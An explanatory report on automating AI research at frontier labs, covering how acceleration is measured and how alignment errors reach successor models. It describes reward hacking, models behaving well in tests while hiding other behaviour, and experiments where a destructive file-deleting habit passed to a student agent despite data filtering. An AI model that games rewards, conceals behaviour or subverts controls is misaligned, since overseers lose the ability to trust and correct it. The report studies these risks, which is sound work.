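# Automating AI research and development: effects on oversight, access and researchers' influence

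## What is being automated, and the three effects to judge

Automated AI research and development means AI systems doing the engineering and research that produce new AI systems, with or without people directing them. Most of it happens inside frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs use agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps by running code and using other tools. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal figures on the work they give to agents, and at both companies the amount is growing fast.

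Automating AI research could have three effects that worry people inside and outside the labs. A model could pass an alignment error, a difference between its behaviour or goals and what its developers intended, to the models it helps build. People and firms with access to the strongest AI could pull ahead of everyone else economically. And researchers could lose influence over the companies that employ them, because those companies would need their labour less. All three could happen before an AI can build its successor unaided. For example, a flaw can pass to a new model through training data that an older model wrote, so it matters how labs divide work between people and AI today.

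### How a lab builds a frontier model

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, summarizes AI development as building a large computer, using it to train a predictor on a very large body of data, then applying other techniques to draw out the abilities the predictor has acquired. In more detail, the process has five steps.

The first is data. Engineers gather text, code and other material, filter out the junk and add examples that people or earlier models wrote for the purpose.

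In pre-training, which comes next, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error slightly. The lab repeats this across the whole dataset, which takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Pachocki tracks progress by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text that the lab kept out of training (lower is better). Abilities appear as perplexity falls, without anyone programming them in. Pachocki says that OpenAI could not have predicted which abilities would appear at what level, so developers have to find out what a model can do after training it.

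In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader matters a great deal because if a model can earn a high score in a way its developers did not intend, training reinforces that behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Evaluation happens during and after training. Staff test checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model, for skill, dangerous abilities and alignment errors.

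The last stage is release. Engineers write the software that serves the model to many users at once, and managers decide who gets it. A lab often begins with internal deployment, which means using the model for its own work. It may then move to staged access, which gives selected users the model or its strongest abilities before others. Once deployed internally, a new model can start helping to build the next one, sometimes before anyone outside the lab has seen it.

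OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the daily research that surrounds these steps: researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merge whatever works into the main training run. A failure anywhere can hold up everything else.

### Who did the work, and who does it now

Until about 2024, people did nearly all AI research and development themselves. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, describe how the work changed at the company. From 2021 to 2023, staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as at any other technology company. Chatbots then began to supply short snippets, which people copied into their editors. Agents that could write and edit whole files followed in 2025, and today's agents run code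 themselves and pass hours of work to other agents. Developers were using old models to help build new ones before these agents existed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that they have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

The table compares the older division of labour with the present one. Its percentages are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete a kind of task on their own. Those for monitoring runs, launching runs and serving code come from the November follow-up to the September report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The others come from press accounts of the follow-up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the figure for analysis, and iXBT's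 *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the one for training environments. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) mentions generating data and testing checkpoints but gives no success rate for them.

| Step | People's work until about 2024 | Agents' work now |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Engineers wrote the filters; contractors wrote and rated example answers | Generate part of the training data |
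| Pre-training | Researchers chose the design; engineers launched and watched the runs | Monitor training runs (79%), launch them (35%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Researchers and engineers wrote the tasks and graders | Build environments for training and evaluation (29%) |
| Evaluation | Researchers wrote the tests and read the results | Test checkpoints; analyse results (58% for analysis in general) |
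| Release | Engineers wrote the serving software; managers decided | Write inference and serving code (25%); people still decide |

Agents do worst at building software that other systems depend on and best at monitoring. This can be consistent with Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, because the two companies count different things. Anthropic counts lines of code, many of which Claude wrote while an engineer directed and reviewed the work. OpenAI counts whole tasks that an agent finished alone, and it warns that its researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

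Choosing what to do is the step that has been automated least. OpenAI sorted its agents' output with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. It is less clear how far design has been automated. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, its September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

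### Three degrees of automation

This report distinguishes three arrangements. In *assistance*, a person does the research and uses AI for parts of it. In *directed automation*, AI does most of the engineering and research while people choose the goals and judge the results. In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human involvement, and the successor does the same. This last idea comes from I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Salvaggio, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the process can run through many agents, automated tests and computers, not only through one program rewriting its own code, as long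 as each round's gains add to the capacity for the next.

The labs define "recursive self-improvement" differently. In its November report, OpenAI uses the term for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI. By that definition, it is already under way. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says it has not reached that point. This can mislead an assessor, because two labs could both report "progress toward recursive self-improvement" and mean quite different things.

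The labs are now somewhere between assistance and directed automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR heard research there advances mainly with AI help and seldom through fully autonomous contributions, even though METR estimated that the company's models were improving at close to twice their earlier pace. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic counts Claude as "leading" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At the far end of the scale, Wen's survey of published experiments,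 *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), finds systems that keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no demonstration yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

A lab can also automate some steps more than others. For example, agents may monitor the training runs while people still choose the design. So it makes more sense to grade each step than the company as a whole.

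Favaro and Clark sketch three futures that correspond loosely to these arrangements. In the first, the trend stalls, either because more compute and data do not produce good research judgement or because chips and electricity run short. Today's AI still spreads through the economy. They think this unlikely because every curve they can measure has so far kept rising. In the second, labs automate most of the development but people still set directions, and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more. Favaro and Clark believe that AI development is probably heading there, though the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the whole (engineers call this Amdahl's law), and human review of code has already become such a bottleneck at Anthropic. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, the pace depends on available compute and the discovery of more efficient methods. People turn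 mostly to oversight, which means seeing what the AI systems in the lab are doing, judging it, and stopping or correcting it.

This is a company's account of its own prospects, and most of the evidence that bears most directly on the question also comes from that company. This report uses the account as a set of conditions for testing each fear. Unequal access, for example, is a problem even if the trend stalls now.

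### The fears, one forecast and one sceptic

Clark's newsletter essay *Automating AI Research*, published a month before the Anthropic piece, describes several ways alignment could go wrong. A badly built training task can reward cheating. A model may behave well in tests while hiding how it would otherwise behave. As AI systems contribute more to the plan for their own training, people may no longer understand that plan well enough to judge it. Small failures could also compound across successor models (models whose data, code, grading or design came partly from an earlier model), since even a technique that is 99.9% accurate accumulates errors when a lab applies it repeatedly.

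His other two concerns are economic, and together they make up the fear about access and inequality. If demand for AI keeps exceeding the supply of compute, someone has to decide who gets it, and Clark doubts that markets will allocate it where society gains most. He also expects companies that employ few people, but own many computers or spend heavily on AI services, to take a growing share of the economy, because an extra dollar would buy more from machines than from staff. The essay does not treat researchers' loss of influence as a separate concern. The argument for that concern starts from researchers' bargaining power, since a lab that depends on scarce staff has to listen when they object, but has less reason to if it can replace their work with compute.

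Clark puts the chance that a frontier model can autonomously train its own successor at about 60% by the end of 2028, and at 30% for 2027. He argues that AI advances mostly through routine work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and scale again, and that agents are getting good at each of these steps. He gives 2027 a lower chance because he thinks some creativity is still necessary, and AI has not yet shown enough of it. If 2028 ends without such a system, he says, the current approach probably has a basic flaw that people will have to fix.

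He is an insider with a stake in the company, but he says the forecast rests mainly on public information, so others can check it. One test he cites, PostTrainBench, is close to what he forecasts, because agents try to improve small open models by further training. In spring 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions human researchers had made. That is substantial, but the task's goal and scoring were fixed in advance. For the forecast to come true, agents must also choose well when nobody has fixed either.

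Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks the prospect is "nonsense". In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (October 2026), he points out that software has been improving through feedback for decades, and says the hard part is research that leads to a more powerful successor. A system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as AI building itself. Clark's event could take place on chips that people designed, in a data centre that people built, and Bentley would be right that the system still depended on them. His objection seriously weakens the idea of runaway self-improvement without human help, but it weakens the three fears much less, because they require only that agents take over a large part of the work.

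### The common cause

All three effects come from compute replacing human labour. Favaro and Clark describe a routine upgrade at Anthropic that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers, and in about two hours Claude found the obscure setting responsible and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken a person two to three days, during which they would have read logs, asked colleagues and noticed other things. When an agent does the search instead, people see less of the work, and more of the money goes to whoever owns the chips. The lab can also get by with fewer engineers, or at least worry less when one threatens to leave.

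None of these consequences is inevitable. Automated reviewers can read changes that no person has time to read. Compute may become cheap enough to spread widely. A small staff may gain influence if each member steers more of the work, but this is hard to judge, as OpenAI's survey shows. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That suggests that much of their colleagues' labour has become replaceable, but the question was hypothetical, and the answers don't show whether the people who supply the core ideas are replaceable too.

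### The order of the questions

An assessor should first measure how far a lab has automated each step and how much faster its research now goes, because the size of every other effect depends on this. Alignment comes next, because a mistake there may be the hardest to reverse. It helps to trace how an error could reach later models, then calculate whether it would grow or die out, and only then ask whether people can still review the work, because a reviewer has to know what to look for. If human review falls short, the safety case depends on automated safety research, and the assessor has to judge whether that can keep pace.

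Access should be judged before inequality, because who can use the strongest tools is recorded, while the effect on incomes takes longer to show and has many other causes. Researchers' influence should come after these, partly because it depends on how much of the work still needs people, and partly because staff who can object, refuse or resign are a check on a lab that handles the other risks badly. It is sensible to decide what to require of the lab only after judging these effects.

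## Measuring how far the research is automated and how much faster it goes

An assessor needs two figures for a lab. The extent of automation is the share of the research and engineering that AI systems do. The acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. A lab could be highly automated with hardly any acceleration, for instance if agents wrote all the code but every experiment still had to wait for computers.

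Most of the detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. The amount of code produced is the weakest guide to the pace of its research. Ratings of how much research Claude leads are somewhat better. Staff estimate the pace directly, but their estimates are unreliable. The strongest evidence is growth on a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, because it measures the models the research produces rather than the activity that goes into it.

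### Counting code and delegated research

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Engineers clearly work differently now, but Claude's share of the code doesn't measure how much faster research goes, since an engineer who used to spend an hour writing code may now spend that hour reviewing it.

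Output per engineer is a little more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its staff don't fully agree about the quality, but many think Claude's code was worse than human-written code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

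Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as a line from before 2025, the eightfold figure still implies, under all standard economic models, that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. As a simplified example, in a Cobb-Douglas model, which economists often use to describe how inputs combine, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the job. If that share is a third, output doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). The result depends heavily on the quality of the code. If half the new lines are padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

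Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A rise that steep probably reflects a real change, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may rate work that resembles its own too generously. To check for this, an assessor could ask people to grade a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. Even an accurate share would not show who chose the research question, because Claude starts from a person's prompt.

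Some of Anthropic's tests don't depend on ratings. In one, each new model receives the same code for training a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

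Anthropic also tests judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Models proposed a next step, and a separate Claude that could see how the session ended judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 was judged better 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 64%. The comparison favours the models because the company deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Both tests measure what a model can do on a set problem, not how often staff let it do such work.

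In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, in Help Net Security, reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A system that needs help that often can be useful, but the label describes its level of skill and doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research is automated or how much faster it goes. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

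### Why staff estimates mislead

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI at all. By October, users of the most capable internal model were claiming an average of about 12 times in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

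If Anthropic's research as a whole were going 12 times faster, the lab would be doing a year's research every month, and no other evidence suggests that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae explains that people put little effort into their answers, and that one person's improvement is not the same as the whole company speeding up.

METR distrusts such answers because of a trial it ran in 2025. It gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. But the developers were wrong about even the direction of the effect on work they had just finished, and better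 tools wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake.

Another error is to value work by how long it would have taken by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of software errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Counting those four years as output overstates the gain, because nobody would have spent four years on the job without Claude. Anthropic's March poll tried to avoid this error by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but the company still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than respondents reported.

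In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also criticised that report's staff survey for its sample size and for the granularity and framing of its questions. METR concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Narrower questions would help. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully delegate up to 20% of their tasks to Claude, mostly tedious ones. An assessor can compare that answer with logs of what people delegated, but there is no log to compare with an answer like "twelve times".

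### From one person's gain to the lab's: Amdahl's law

Even an accurate twelvefold gain for one person would not make the lab twelve times faster. Amdahl's law explains why. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI speeds up a share *p* of that time by a factor *s*, and the rest, 1 − *p*, goes on as before. The project now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

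speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI does 80% of the work (*p* = 0.8) ten times faster (*s* = 10), the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, a speed-up of 1/0.28, or about 3.6. Even if AI did its part instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/0.2 = 5. The work that AI doesn't speed up now takes 71% of the project's time (0.20 out of 0.28), up from 20%, so the lab would have to speed up that work to make its next large gain.

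The formula shows how the twelvefold figure from the polls could be compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic is going about twice as fast. If AI made people 12 times faster at work that used to take 55% of a project's time, the whole project would go about twice as fast. If optimising training code took 5% of the time, the 52-fold gain would shorten the project by only about 5%.

The value of *p* has to be a share of time before automation, including the hours when people can only wait for an experiment to run. Claude's 80% share of the code doesn't measure time, so it can't be used for *p*.

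The formula also assumes that the lab does the same work as before, one step after another, but cheap labour changes what people try. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that one Anthropic researcher described discovering promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying ten ideas at once can speed up a discovery by more than Amdahl's law implies, though it takes more compute. The part of the work that AI doesn't speed up can also grow, as code review has at Anthropic.

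### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR avoided many of these problems by measuring the models themselves. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. It took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. The team held about 15 interviews. Its other material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount and spending on agents, according to METR's list, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

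The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index is useful because models become too capable for single benchmarks to measure. For example, METR could establish only that Mythos Preview handles tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what its tasks could measure.

METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a pseudonymous commenter who redrew METR's chart, uses a current trend of 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives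 about 15 points a year before October 2025.

That confidence interval comes from one way of analysing the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the models it included, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez adds that almost all of the estimates were near 2. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4.

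METR based its overall conclusion on the index and other evidence, some of which Anthropic redacted. Team members disagreed, but most came to believe that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or to 3.

Part of the acceleration is visible only in models that the public cannot use. Anthropic completed training runs for three of them between July and October, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical report released with that model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR says its own figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. People who work only from public releases will therefore notice a change of pace later than the lab does.

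The cause of the acceleration was harder to find than its pace was to measure. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules it out as the cause. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but by Rodriguez's account they don't explain why it has lasted. The timing fits AI assistance, because the scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. Based on the timing, the interviews and the redacted evidence, METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

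METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute (reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). Some other input would have had to increase a great deal to cause it, and the work of AI agents is an obvious candidate. Anthropic has not disputed METR's result. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

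### Other readings of the same data

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection the strongest. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. A straight line fitted to scores that include such a jump is steeper than the trend before or after it. Allowing for that, Ord puts the acceleration at about 1.4. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, but it comes from a different calculation, so neither confirms the other. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the scores quite well.

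Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. METR does report that the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. This is a fair defence of METR's judgement, but outsiders can't check that evidence. An assessor with access could ask how much compute went into each model, then test whether Mythos scored higher than its compute would predict. The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy attaches a threshold to a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

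In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the doubling without crediting it to agents. Frontier models' scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when labs introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to get better at working through problems. The change came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and OpenAI did so before agents were good enough to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic is getting the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

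This fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, but METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since then. A better training method should steepen the trend once, whereas help from ever-better agents should keep steepening it. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further recently, which slightly favours the explanation that agents are helping. Scores from the next few models will be better evidence than further argument about the present ones.

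METR suggests two possible reasons why the factor is smaller when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case some of the doubling would be catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so the comparison makes its recent progress look too small. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the issue with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he ended up convinced by it.

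A more serious limit is that the index is made up of tasks that a program or another model can grade. These are easier to train on than messy work with no agreed answer, so progress could be much slower on choosing research directions, the part of research that people still do. METR accepts this, but points out that an index can also miss real gains, since improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much even while AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, though, so this example doesn't show that messy work has sped up.

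A 2026 paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, which Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduce on METR's website, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Better AI adds research effort, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose every doubling of capability takes twice as much effort as the one before. If a doubling lets AI supply only 1.5 times as much effort, the next one takes a third longer (2/1.5 = 1.33), and progress slows unless the lab adds people or compute. If AI supplies three times as much, the next doubling takes a third less time, and progress speeds up even if the lab adds neither.

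A lab could be moving at twice its old pace in either case, so METR's estimate doesn't show which one applies. thezvi notes that on a naive extrapolation full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but the extrapolation assumes the feedback is strong enough to keep the acceleration going. METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months. It is not confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information.

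### What labs could measure instead

Much of this uncertainty exists because outsiders have to reinterpret data that labs collect for other purposes. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that labs, governments and independent researchers could track specifically to measure automation. They argue that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering, neglect the choice of research ideas, and provide little information about how automation affects safety work or oversight. The table groups the main proposals by the question each helps to answer.

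| Question | What to track | Effort for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI speed up safety research as much as capabilities research? | AI performance on research tasks; staff surveys | Fairly low |
| | Randomized trials comparing people and AI | Much higher |
| What happens to oversight? | AI use in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; what AI systems have permission to do | Lowest of the oversight metrics |
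| | Incidents in which AI systems subvert controls | Somewhat higher |
| | Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Highest |
| How much of the work is automated? | Researcher headcount; distribution of compute; capital's share of research spending | Fairly low |

Capital's share of a lab's spending is the share that goes on things such as compute rather than on people. It should rise if compute is replacing researchers, so it helps show how much the lab still needs its staff, but it would also rise if the lab paid for a bigger training run. Headcount can rise despite automation, because a fast-growing lab may hire researchers while automating much of what they used to do. Records of how researchers spend their time would help to separate these cases and would provide a measured value of *p* for Amdahl's law.

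Chan and colleagues similarly recommend combining metrics. They would worry more if AI systems were making more high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated work were also increasing than if only one of these were happening. Randomized trials would best address the self-report problem because they compare measured results with and without AI. But they are expensive, and staff would have to do part of their work without tools they now use every day.

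Labs have commercial reasons to keep some of these figures secret. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. They name compute, capital share, high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents as good candidates for this reporting. Independent researchers can start without the labs' cooperation by estimating compute use and headcount from public sources. Industry totals could show whether automation is spreading, but they would hide one lab moving much faster than the rest, so anyone assessing that lab would still need the lab's own figures.

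## Tracing how an alignment error reaches later models

When models improve faster, staff may have less time to find a flaw before the next model starts training. Whether the next model acquires the flaw depends on what the older model contributes to it. The table lists five kinds of contribution, with the signs an assessor could look for and the best evidence so far.

| Route | What the older model supplies | How a flaw would show | Best evidence |
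|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Example answers, code and reasoning | The new model has a habit of the old one, perhaps with no trace of it in the data | Many laboratory experiments; one minor production case |
| Grading | Scores, or choices between answers | The new model drifts towards what the grader favours | Laboratory experiments on small models |
| Environments and tests | Tasks and the programs that score them | Cheating on tasks, then reckless behaviour elsewhere | Flawed environments in production, but nothing public on whether models built them |
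| Code and infrastructure | Software for training, testing and monitoring | The same fault in several models at once | Production errors, but nothing public on whether a model wrote the faulty code |
| Research direction | Decisions about what to study | Safety questions that nobody works on | Argument, plus one loosely related experiment |

### Training data

Developers often train one model on another's output, which they call distillation. DeepSeek used reasoning data from its R1 model to train smaller models, and Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also rely on distillation, according to *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). If the older model writes bad examples, the new one may copy them, but staff can look for them and remove them. Subliminal learning is harder to prevent because a trait passes through data unrelated to it.

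Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their paper in *Nature* in 2026. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as pandas, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. From 30,000 answers they removed any that weren't correctly formatted numbers, and kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, by training it further on this small dataset. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction. When asked for their favourite animal, students named the teacher's more often than the control did for several of the ten animals tested.

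This would be hard to stop with a filter. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the panda-loving model's numbers from ordinary ones, it scored 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that traits can also transfer through ordinary language, in faithful paraphrases, even when the text contradicted the teacher's preference.

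The effect varies greatly. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for its control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect for anything tested.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a harmful habit could pass from one model to another. They trained a teacher agent to delete files and accounts, then had it carry out safe tasks that never called for deletion. They removed every record that named a destructive tool or matched any of 25 word patterns, such as "remov" and "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. On ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, the student's first action was destructive 35.5% of the time,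 compared with 1.2% for the same model without this training. In a second test, where agents could investigate before acting and their commands took effect, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the model without this training. An AI auditor that read the records one at a time didn't prevent the transfer either.

This is the closest laboratory match to the fear that an alignment error will reach later models, because a dangerous behavior persisted despite a reasonable inspection of the data. The rate of that behavior ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs with the same design, so testing one student model could easily mislead a lab about the next.

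A serious objection to all of these experiments is that they used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights (its internal numbers). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that transfer was strongest at intermediate add-on sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. One student named wolves 50.4% of the time under the prompt used in its training but only 12.9% without it, close to the untrained model's 8.9%.

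They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a stable channel. That is probably right for the small open models they tested, but it is less clear for frontier models. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model.

Cloud and colleagues also found transfer mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. A lab that pre-trains its next model from scratch gives it a new base, so hidden traits should pass less easily between generations than between versions of one model. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) finds much weaker transfer between different models. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits did pass between different models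 when the teacher answered a broad range of questions, and a lab's training data is likely to be broad. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that a student can pick up a hidden trait more precisely as the model-written dataset grows.

An inherited flaw may differ from the original. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that students sometimes acquired a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. An inherited flaw may also appear only in some circumstances. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for owls down a chain of ten models, where it weakened but survived. When they removed the default system prompt, the last students never mentioned owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed the preference.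 An assessor should therefore test for related flaws as well as the known one, under several prompts, and measure the model's internal activity where possible.

### Grading and reward signals

A grader can pass a flaw to a new model without writing any training text, because its scores determine which of the new model's own answers training reinforces. If a grader scores confident answers too highly, the new model will learn to sound confident.

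OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless quirk in production models that began with a reward and ended up in training data. The models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, that reward favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

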